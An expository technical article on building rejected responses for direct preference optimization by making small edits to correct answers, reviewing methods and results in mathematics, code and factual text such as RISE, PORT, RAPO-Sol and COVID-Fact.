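# Rejected responses made by small edits for direct preference optimization, and what they teach a model

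## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and edited negatives

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, teaching it to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO has stayed in use, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a DPO stage with 200,000 prompts between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

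Every prompt needs a rejected response. Developers can easily make one, called an edited negative, by changing a number, name or label in the preferred response to introduce a known error and leaving the rest unchanged. Most preference data instead contains sampled negatives, which are responses that a model wrote from scratch and that a person, a program or another model judged worse or wrong.

A problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, gives a small example. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell altogether? A preferred response and an edited negative could read:

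> Preferred: In May Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips. Altogether she sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips.
>
> Rejected: In May Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips. Altogether she sold 48 + 24 = 62 clips.

Edit distance (Levenshtein distance) is the usual measure of how close two such texts are. It is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For the clips pair it is 1, because only the 7 has to be replaced with a 6. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts edits in characters, while *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the texts token by token. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo minimally revise answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the answers and revisions still differed by 1,108 characters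 on average.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

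$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it. A product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so people work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values nearer zero mean a more likely text. A gain of 0.5 in log-probability makes a response about 1.65 times as likely, while a loss of 1.5 leaves it with about 22% of its earlier probability. The sum covers only the response. The implementation in *Q-Reflector* (2026), for instance, includes the end-of-response token and leaves out the prompt and any padding.

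Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses. Its loss is the average of $-\log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ over the tokens of each response, so training raises the probability of every token. Because SFT uses no rejected responses, it can also raise the probability of bad ones. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on correct GSM8K solutions and tracked the probability of incorrect solutions to the same problems. That probability rose too, and ended up close to that of the correct solutions. The clips pair illustrates why, since a model that learns to write the first text also learns nearly all of the second.

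### The DPO loss

DPO usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. Developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, and train the other copy, the policy. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gains in log-probability of the two responses:

$$g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

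$$g_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. The other symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response ("w" for winning) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for losing).
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with $\theta$ standing for the parameters that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which never changes.
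- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

Each gain is the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The margin, $g_w - g_l$, is the preferred response's gain minus the rejected response's gain.

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an older model of human choice in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy should earn high reward without drifting far from the reference model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly drifting is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the reward can be written in terms of the best policy for this trade-off, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a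 term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves the loss above, which doesn't need a separate scoring model.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, which is the default in the original DPO paper and the value Pang and colleagues chose for GSM8K after trying values from 0.05 to 1. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If the preferred response then gains 0.5 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 1.5, the margin becomes $0.5 - (-1.5) = 2$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.2, $\sigma(0.2)$ is about 0.550, and the loss falls to 0.598. The loss falls slowly because $\beta$ is small, and a margin of 10 is needed to reach 0.313.

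The loss is also 0.598 if the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 3, because the loss depends only on the margin. The preferred response is then less likely than before training, an outcome known as likelihood displacement.

The size of each update also depends on the margin. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot \text{margin})$, so pairs that the policy already separates well count for less. In the example, the weight goes from 0.050 to 0.045. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising one log-probability and lowering the other without this weight on a summarization task, and the resulting model filled its summaries with the word "when".

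Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, the margin is a sum of per-token terms. In the clips pair, the tokens before the 72 or the 62 have the same context in both responses, so their terms cancel, but the terms for the changed number do not. The words after it are the same in both responses, but their terms do not fully cancel because they follow different numbers.

### Where rejected responses come from

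Rejected responses often come from a ranking. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, a judge (now usually another language model) scores them, and a low-scoring one becomes the rejected response. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them with the open model gpt-oss-120b, and using the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest as rejected. The candidates can also come from a pool of other models, as they did for Tülu 3, a set of open models from 2024. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having GPT-4o judge Tülu 3's responses cost about $10,000.

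A judge is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem and paired those that ended in the right number with those that ended in a wrong one. Because this checks only the final number, a solution can pass despite bad reasoning, or fail for reasons unrelated to the step a developer hoped to correct.

A method that requires less work is to take the rejected response from a weaker model without checking each pair. *Olmo 3* uses preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. Some of the smaller model's responses will be fine, perhaps better than the preferred responses they are paired with, so the method relies on the larger model's responses being better on average.

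Developers can also ask a model for a bad answer. *RLCD* (2023), an early example, gave the same model two versions of a prompt, one encouraging a trait such as harmlessness and one discouraging it. It labelled the outputs by which prompt produced them, without scoring them, and used the pairs to train a scoring model instead of using DPO. Later prompts specify the fault in more detail. *LegalDrill* (2026) tells a teacher model to play a confused student whose reasoning contains a particular error and ends at the opposite of the correct answer. *SALUTE* (2026), which covers questions about defence, shows the generator the good answer and asks for a fluent one with one or two subtle defects, at 60% to 120% of the good answer's length.

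That last prompt is close to editing, but an edited negative keeps the words of the preferred response wherever possible. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, had models inject errors into their own correct mathematics solutions, changing around ten tokens in a step. For *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), Gemini-3.0-Pro altered good responses to safety-related prompts, using an error type drawn at random from five. The researchers then trained a second model on 3,000 of these alterations and used it to produce more. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which concerns extracting information from text, uses a weaker model's mistake if there is a suitable one and otherwise makes a minimal change to the correct answer.

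### The case for edits

With an edited negative, the developer knows what is wrong and where. If the edit changes a sum to 48 + 24 = 62, the response contains an error regardless of how a judge rates its prose. But a sampled negative may contain no error. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports experiments on teaching models updated facts, in which the rejected responses were the models' own earlier answers. For Qwen3, only 13% of those answers were factually wrong, and after ordinary DPO the model scored 0.359 lower than it had after further pretraining alone. For Gemma4, 73% of the rejected answers were wrong, and the drop was 0.011.

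Knowing how a response was made is not enough to label it correctly. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used different system prompts to produce two groups of responses and labelled one group better in advance, but a judge ranked them the other way round. The clips pair avoids this problem because its label rests on arithmetic, but pairs made by editing style or tone would be open to it.

Edits also keep length and style fixed. In one of the datasets in *Style-Debiased DPO*, the rejected response was longer than the preferred one in at least 98% of pairs, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 on average. To limit such differences, the LLM-jp-4 developers discarded any pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences to how the responses are produced: usually in isolation, so they diverge in ways irrelevant to quality. D'Oosterlinck and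 colleagues note that the more ways two responses differ, the harder it is for training to credit the right difference.

An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that DPO can greatly amplify an incidental difference between responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1. When both responses had three headings, the average hardly changed. The model had learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the number of headings in either response. If the two responses in most pairs also differ in length or layout, there is a fair chance that training will amplify that difference too, whereas the responses in the clips pair differ only in the sum.

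### Two doubts

If a model would almost never make the error in an edited response, such as writing 62 after "48 + 24 =", making that error even less likely may teach it very little. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a rejected response should be a plausible failure and not an arbitrary corruption. For their work on extracting structured records from text, they counted which labels a fine-tuned model confused and used the counts to choose many of their edits.

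*Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) directly measures how probable wrong reasoning is under the model being trained, using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about audio clips. A separate model invented wrong reasoning in the format and length of the correct reasoning. Under the original model, the average token in these invented errors had a probability of about 8%, against 46% in wrong reasoning the model had produced itself. After SFT the figures were 14% and 20%, so most of the gap had closed before DPO began. Training on the invented errors also produced a better model than training on the model's own errors. This may be partly because there were more of them, since a single round of sampling yielded 4,100 usable examples from 50,000 questions and invention yielded 31,400.

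These were whole passages of new reasoning, so the result applies only loosely to edits. An edited negative shares nearly all its tokens with a good response, so its average probability will look high even if the model would never write the one changed token.

The other doubt is whether DPO handles near-identical texts well. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a filter that removes any pair whose similarity ratio reaches 0.90, on the grounds that no meaningful signal remains. It would remove the clips pair, whose ratio is about 0.99. Xu and colleagues kept such pairs but warned that their similarity can easily lower the probability of the correct solution, and they added a term to the loss to prevent this. Fodeh and colleagues have the same worry about the few tokens that decide whether a record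 is right, and they also worry that much of DPO's update goes to tokens that make no difference.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, object to near misses, which are plausible wrong responses close to a right one, for another reason. Take a programming task whose answer is `max(xs)`, the largest number in a list. The wrong answer `min(xs)` differs from it on the main point of the task. The wrong answer `max(0, max(xs))` fails only when every number is negative, so it gives DPO less contrast to learn from. In their experiments on Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B, rejected responses that the reference model assigned lower probability tended to train better models.

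Cai and colleagues' results are in tension with the first doubt. Making an edit more realistic means choosing an error to which the model already gives some probability, and their results favour errors to which it gives less. However, they compared sampled responses and did not test edits. Researchers had already disagreed about how far apart the two responses should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes one camp that wants the largest possible gap in quality and another that wants the smallest possible difference.

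## Small errors injected into solutions in mathematics and code

In mathematics, rejected responses are easy to make by editing correct solutions, because changing a single number usually makes a solution wrong. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) made them without a language model. It split the solutions in GSM8K's training set into steps and replaced every digit in a step with a random one, so "48 / 2 = 24" might become "71 / 5 = 90". The original step was the preferred response, the corrupted copy was the rejected one, and the prompt contained the problem and any earlier steps.

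The main experiments used Falcon2-11B, which solved 54.7% of GSM8K's test problems before training. SFT on the correct steps raised this to 55.4%, and DPO with the corrupted steps then raised it to 58.9%. With three corrupted copies of each step instead of one, accuracy was 59.3%. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions not used in this training, accuracy fell from 31.5% to 30.7% after SFT, then rose to 35.0% after DPO, though the test has only 254 questions.

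Lahlou and colleagues also had weaker models write the rejected steps, and randomized the digits in those too, to make sure they were wrong. GSM8K accuracy was 53.7% with steps from Gemma-2B-it and 56.1% with steps from Llama-7B. Both kinds of rejected steps had random digits, so the edited ones probably did better because they shared their wording with the preferred steps.

A model would hardly ever write "71 / 5 = 90", so the result is evidence against the idea that an error must be plausible to be useful, although plausible errors might still work better. Lahlou and colleagues suggested having a language model make slight changes to correct steps, and Xu and colleagues did this four months later.

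### How RISE makes its pairs

Xu and colleagues call their method RISE, for error-injected self-editing. They applied it to Qwen2 and Llama-3.1, two families of open models from 2024. Their training set had about 9,000 problems, more than half of them from AQuA. Most of the others came from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems, or were rewritten versions of those. The procedure has five steps:

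1. The model writes five step-by-step solutions to each problem.
2. A comparison with the known answer sorts them into correct and incorrect. The researchers pick one of each at random and drop the problem if all five solutions fall on the same side. This left about 4,500 problems.
3. The same model edits each step of the correct solution, using an error type drawn at random.
4. A filter removes any edited step whose edit distance from the original reaches a set threshold.
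5. One edited step per problem for Qwen2, or three for Llama-3.1, goes into the training set together with the pair of whole solutions.

Xu and colleagues used the same model for the editing because they thought it might recognize the tokens where it was most likely to go wrong. They chose the error types by looking at mistakes in the models' own solutions. Applied to the clips problem, the five types could look like this:

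| Error type | Operation | Correct step | Edited step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | Replace | 48 + 24 = 72 | 48 + 24 = 62 |
| Substitution of a number or symbol | Replace | 48 / 2 = 24 | 46 / 2 = 23 |
| Omission of a term | Delete | 48 + 24 = 72 | 48 = 48 |
| Order of calculation | Swap | 48 / 2 = 24 | 2 / 48 = 24 |
| Calculation symbol | Replace | 48 + 24 = 72 | 48 − 24 = 72 |

The prompt for a calculation error gives the model the problem, the solution so far and the current step, with instructions to make the calculation wrong by changing a number, or several related numbers, and not to mention the error. The other four prompts differ mainly in the requested change.

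This procedure does not check that the edited step is wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that mathematics is so sensitive to small changes that even a small model will almost always produce an error when asked for one. That is usually true, but swapping the terms of 48 + 24 gives 24 + 48, which is still correct, and the edit-distance filter would keep it. They also use every step of a correct solution without checking it, reasoning that most such steps are accurate. Some pairs may therefore be mislabeled.

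### The loss, and where the edited step stops

For an edited pair, RISE applies the DPO loss to a single step. The two responses are the correct step and its edited version, and the prompt is the problem together with the correct steps before it. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ for this loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ for the DPO loss on the pair of whole solutions, the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[g_w < 0]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

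The last part is a likelihood term, which counters drops in the probability of the correct text. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the preferred step or solution, as in SFT, and $g_w$ is that text's gain. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[g_w < 0]$ equals 1 when the gain is negative and 0 otherwise, so the term applies only when the preferred text is less likely than under the reference model. Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.4 and $\lambda$ to 0.05.

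In an edited pair, the rejected response and its loss both end with the altered step, so they include none of the later errors it would cause. For example, if the altered step is "In May Natalia sold 48 / 2 = 34 clips", the response ends before the total is calculated as 48 + 34 = 82 clips.

This keeps the training signal close to the error. In a longer rejected response, 48 + 34 = 82 would be correct arithmetic on a wrong number, but DPO would lower the probability of that line too. However, the edited pairs don't show where an error leads or how to notice one a few lines later. The incorrect solutions in the whole-solution pairs continue to a wrong answer, but the model sampled them, so they differ from the correct solutions in many other ways.

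Other researchers have the model carry the error through the rest of the solution. *LEMMA* (2025) prompts a model to act as a careless student, insert an error of a given type, and continue without correcting it until it reaches a wrong final answer. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) prompts a model to misread the diagram at one point in a correct geometry solution and continue reasoning from that mistake.

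### What the edited pairs add

RISE raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH. The table compares RISE with other ways of training the same model, including SFT and several variations on the edits.

| Training of Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |
| DPO on whole-solution pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
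| RISE, edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| RISE, no likelihood term | 88.2 | 59.4 |
| RISE, mostly calculation errors | 88.2 | 59.0 |
| RISE, mostly substitution errors | 88.1 | 58.6 |
| RISE, mostly omitted terms | 87.8 | 58.7 |
| RISE, generic "introduce an error" prompt | 88.3 | 59.7 |
| RISE, standard version | 88.4 | 59.9 |

Ordinary DPO on whole solutions accounts for most of the gain. The edited pairs added 1.7 points on MATH, or about 85 of the 5,000 test problems, and one or two problems on GSM8K. A MATH score near 60% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so many of the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

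Removing the edited pairs also halves the number of pairs, because Qwen2 had one edited pair and one whole-solution pair per problem. More training data could therefore explain part of the 1.7 points, but probably not all, since Qwen2-7B's accuracy on both tests fell when Xu and colleagues used more than one edited pair per problem. Llama-3.1-8B did best with three edited pairs, perhaps because its solutions were about three steps longer.

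Edited pairs alone worked about as well as whole-solution pairs alone (58.1% against 58.2%). Making an edited pair requires only a correct solution, whereas a sampled pair also requires the model to get the same problem wrong at least once. Edits could therefore extend training to problems that a model always solves, but it is unclear whether this would help. When Xu and colleagues sampled more than five solutions per problem, they found usable pairs for more problems, but the resulting models were less accurate. They suspect that the added problems were ones the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

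The type of error seems to matter less than the design of RISE suggests. A random mix of the five types did better than any mix dominated by one type, and Xu and colleagues conclude that variety helps. But a prompt that asked for an error in the current step, without naming a type, reached 59.7%. When a model wrote ten prompts for each error type and the researchers chose among them at random, the score was 59.3%. A developer could probably skip the list of error types, at least for Qwen2-7B.

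### Error counts

If RISE works as intended, the trained model should make fewer errors of the kinds RISE injects. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o find the first error in each wrong MATH solution and classify it. They checked 50 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 46.

For Qwen2-7B, calculation errors made up about 60% of the total, and the five types together about 75%. RISE reduced errors from wrong substitutions and omitted terms, but ordinary DPO did not. This is the most direct evidence that the edits taught the model what they were meant to teach. Errors outside the five types, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, became more common after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller after RISE. Because GPT-4o recorded only the first error in each solution, some of these may be mistakes that went unrecorded before training because another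 error came first.

On MATH, 34% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors were calculation errors, 28% were wrong substitutions and 29% fell outside the five types. For Ministral-8B, the figures were 27%, 27% and 34%. Errors in the order of calculation and in calculation symbols together made up about 3% of each model's errors. RISE picks the error type at random, so if each type is equally likely, two-fifths of its attempted edits are of these two types.

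Such slips also matter less on harder problems. RISE did not change the scores of Qwen2-72B and Llama-3.1-70B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, and Xu and colleagues say that subtle errors did not cause the models' failures there. On the competition problems in Odyssey-MATH, Qwen2-72B rose from 45.7% to 49.4%, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 60.4% to 58.9%. Both models gained about one point on MATH. Step-DPO, an earlier method that uses GPT-4 to help label individual steps, brought Qwen2-72B to 70.8% on MATH, one point above RISE. At 7B, RISE scored higher, with 59.9% against 55.8% for Step-DPO.

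### How much is left after the controls

Training on the correct solutions alone (the SFT row in the table) brought Qwen2-7B to 59.1% on MATH, higher than ordinary DPO and only 0.8 points below RISE. Training without any rejected responses therefore achieved 6.9 of the 7.7 points that RISE gained.

SFT did much more damage elsewhere. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, the share of cells filled in correctly fell from 21.5% to 12.5% after SFT but rose to 23.2% after RISE. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the score fell from 43.9% to 31.1% after SFT but rose to 47.5% after RISE. Lahlou and colleagues saw smaller drops in Falcon2-11B's scores on algebra and science questions after SFT on GSM8K. Preference training therefore seems to have protected abilities that SFT weakened. The edits may have contributed little to this, but we can't tell from Xu and colleagues' comparison,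 which gives no ZebraLogic or HumanEval scores for ordinary DPO with the same mathematics problems.

They did compare RISE with ordinary DPO on mathematics in several other settings:

| Model and training problems | MATH, DPO (%) | MATH, RISE (%) | RISE's lead on MATH | RISE's lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, main set | 58.2 | 59.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, 15,000 GSM8K and MATH problems | 57.5 | 58.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
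| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 51.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.18 | 54.86 | 0.68 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.00 | 75.06 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

RISE was ahead in every case, so its advantage is probably real, but it is small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate of these models, the advantage was three problems on MATH and six on GSM8K. Ordinary DPO also helped that model little, adding 0.64 points on MATH. Models have improved a lot since, and these experiments give little reason to expect that teaching a strong model to avoid arithmetic slips would raise its scores much.

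Gains over the starting model are weaker evidence than they appear. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Nemotron-8B on pairs of mathematics solutions sampled from Nemotron-4B, testing every combination of correct and incorrect answers. The starting model scored about 71.1% on a group of mathematics tests. All four combinations improved on that score, even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones, though preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from whether the final answer is right.

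Their pairs were sampled, so the two solutions could differ in many ways besides correctness. Edited pairs tend to have fewer such differences. It would be useful to test this by training a model to prefer the incorrect, edited steps in RISE. If accuracy still rose, the model could not be learning much from the errors themselves.

### Errors injected into code

Xu and colleagues also tried RISE on programming. They sampled 50 solutions for each of about 2,000 medium and hard LeetCode tasks, which gave them 873 pairs of whole solutions, and added edited pairs made with the generic prompt to reach a total of 1,473. Qwen2-7B's score on HumanEval rose from 43.9% to 46.3% with ordinary DPO and to 47.6% with RISE, a difference of about two tasks between the methods. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, it rose from 42.2% to 43.4% with DPO and to 44.2% with RISE. The model trained with RISE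 on mathematics alone had already reached 47.5% on HumanEval, so injecting errors into code had no clear benefit of its own on that test.

*RAPO-Sol* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares code edits in more detail. It uses Solidity, the main language for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer assets on a blockchain. The preferred response was a real contract, and a set of rules produced the rejected one. In the paper's example, a function lets only the owner withdraw the contract's balance. The rejected version differs only in lacking the line that checks who is calling, so anyone can take the money.

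They compared three kinds of edit:

- Surface edits rename variables or add comments and unused statements, and mostly leave the program's behaviour unchanged.
- General logic edits flip comparisons, replace arithmetic operators or swap nearby statements, as could be done in any language.
- Solidity edits remove validation checks, make private functions public, replace the amount sent with zero, or alter the handling of payments.

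The researchers fine-tuned three code models of about 7B parameters on the real contracts, then ran DPO with one rejected contract per preferred one. Before DPO, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 38.7 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the real contract. After DPO, it scored 37.7 with surface edits, 39.0 with general logic edits and 41.3 with Solidity edits. Only the Solidity edits improved both BLEU and a second similarity measure for all three models.

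The surface edits are a helpful control. They used the same preferred contracts but mostly introduced no error, and the models gained little. This suggests that the Solidity edits did not help simply by giving the models further training on good contracts. Oddly, general logic edits did hardly any better than the surface edits, even though a flipped comparison is a serious bug.

The measures may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues did not compile or run the generated contracts, and their second measure gives extra weight to Solidity-specific words, including many that the Solidity edits target. By contrast, a missing owner check hardly affects the BLEU score because the contracts average more than 1,700 tokens, so a gain of 2.5 BLEU points must mostly reflect other changes in the text. The results show that the models wrote contracts more like the real ones, but not whether those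 contracts were safer.

Smaller edits worked better. The Solidity rules change a set fraction of the places in a contract where they could apply, always at least one. Raising that fraction from 10% to 70% lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's BLEU score from 41.3 to 37.6, below its score before DPO, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that a contract with many errors doesn't resemble what a model would plausibly write. Their filter checks only that the edited contract is structurally intact, so some edits may be harmless. For example, changing where a function keeps its input data may affect only the cost of running it.

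The secure and insecure versions of a long program may differ by only a few tokens, so *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) restricts the preference loss to those tokens. With this loss alone, models produced broken code, which security analysers did not flag. The researchers therefore added an SFT loss on the remaining tokens of the secure version.

### Injected errors and a model's own errors

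Injected errors can also train a separate scoring model. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, took a good piece of reasoning for each of 3,000 mathematics problems and 3,000 programming problems, and produced several flawed versions of it. The seven kinds of flaw for mathematics include arithmetic slips, mismatched units, dropped cases and unsupported jumps, and the seven for code include missed edge cases, off-by-one reasoning and algorithms that would take too long to run. Some of these are planning errors, which RISE's five types do not cover.

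The scoring model learned to rank the good reasoning above the flawed versions and to predict ratings from a language-model judge. Han and colleagues then used its scores in reinforcement learning. The model being trained wrote the reasoning, and a frozen model turned it into an answer or a program. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.9% on four code tests, compared with 52.3% when the reward depended only on whether the final result was correct. On four mathematics tests, it averaged 69.2%, compared with 64.7%. The mathematics gain was smaller for the newer Qwen3-4B, from 71.5% to 72.3%. The full reward multiplied the quality score by how much the reasoning helped the frozen model, so the injected errors can account for only part of these gains.

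Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that what models learn from injected errors often does not carry over to their own errors. They trained three models of 1B to 1.5B parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, with supervised learning rather than DPO. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted wrong steps, each followed by a statement that a mistake had occurred and then the correct step. The loss skipped the wrong steps, so the models were trained to recognize and correct them but not to produce them.

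The injected errors were realistic. For multiplication, the researchers collected 100 solutions with errors from each model trained on clean solutions. Given 10,000 tries, the error generator exactly reproduced at least 95% of those errors. But in Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognized 94% of injected errors and only 8% of the errors that the cleanly trained model had made. In multiplication, it recognized 78% of the cleanly trained model's errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the same wrong step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to context, because a model makes its own errors at particular points in particular problems and random injection does not match those points.

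RISE could have a similar weakness, because the model edits steps it has just written correctly, and it is less likely to need help with those steps. The comparison is loose, since RISE trains a model to avoid errors, while Wu and colleagues trained models to correct them afterwards. RISE's error counts also suggest that some of the training carried over to the mistakes Qwen2-7B made on its own.

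Using a model's real mistakes avoids the mismatch. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu and Zhu (2025) use a verifier to find wrong solutions that are nearly correct and to give the most informative pairs more weight in the DPO loss. With a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, they report more targeted improvements than from SFT or unweighted DPO, especially on problems where the numbers were close to correct but the logic was inconsistent. In *MDPO* (2025), some of the pairs are made by having a language model correct a wrong step instead of injecting an error. The corrected step is the preferred response and the original is the rejected one.

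## False details in factual text, explanations and image descriptions

Changing a word in ordinary prose often leaves it true, whereas changing a number in a correct sum almost always makes it wrong. For example, in the sentence "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak," replacing "approved" with "authorized" barely changes the meaning, and replacing "the first" with "an" leaves a weaker claim that is still true. Replacing 2019 with 2017 makes the sentence false, but also inconsistent, because 2017 is only three years after 2014. DPO on that pair might teach a model to avoid the inconsistency without teaching it when the vaccine was approved.

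Whether a detail counts as false also depends on the task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish details that contradict a source text from details that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article never mentions China, a summary that says China has started vaccine trials is unfaithful to the article, even if China did start them. They cite summarization research in which more than half of the unsupported entities that models added were factually correct. Inserting an unsupported detail makes a summary worse, but it may leave an answer to a general question correct.

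### Blanking out words and filling them in

Researchers generated false text to train classifiers before DPO existed. For example, a dialogue system may use a classifier to choose the best of several candidate replies. Developers usually trained such classifiers with real replies as good examples and replies from other, randomly chosen conversations as bad ones. The random replies were mostly off topic, so the classifiers learned to check little besides whether a reply was on topic.

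Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, made harder examples with a method they call mask-and-fill. They blanked out two or more random spans in a reply related to the conversation and had a version of GPT-2 fill the gaps. The model was trained to fill gaps using the right conversation, but to make bad replies they gave it an unrelated conversation. For example, a guest's reply about enjoying a hotel could become one about enjoying a marriage.

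Some fills could still make sense by accident. To reduce that risk, the researchers barred the blanked words from returning and cut the probability of the ten words closest in meaning to them by a factor of 100. They also discarded results that differed from the original by fewer than two content words, which would exclude the one-word edits common in later work on DPO.

A short factual claim needs a more precise change. Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021), in *COVID-Fact*, built a collection of true and false claims about COVID-19 by replacing one word or expression at a time:

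1. A classifier trained to judge scientific claims picks out the words that matter most to its verdict, such as "facilitate" in a claim that closed environments facilitate transmission.
2. A language model trained on coronavirus papers proposes 10 to 30 versions of the claim with that word replaced.
3. Another classifier, trained to recognize contradictions, gives each version a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly it contradicts the original.
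4. The researchers keep the three highest-scoring versions, provided that they score above 0.9.

In this example "facilitate" became "prevent". The researchers had considered taking opposites from a dictionary of antonyms, but many nouns have none. In a report on a clinical trial, replacing "humans" with "mice" reverses the claim, though few people would call them antonyms.

To choose the threshold, the researchers compared the contradiction scores with crowd workers' judgments of 150 claims, each with five altered versions. The workers confirmed 76% of the versions scoring above 0.9 and 93% of those scoring above 0.995, but far fewer versions passed the higher threshold. The researchers chose 0.9, which gave them 4,042 false claims from 1,407 true ones.

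These percentages probably overstate how many of the claims are false, because the workers judged only whether the original claim implied the new one. A new claim can be true even if the original doesn't imply it. One published example changes "rare allergic reactions" to "systemic allergic reactions", but a reaction can be both. Another changes "FDA" to "WHO" in a claim about taking key action, but both bodies could have acted.

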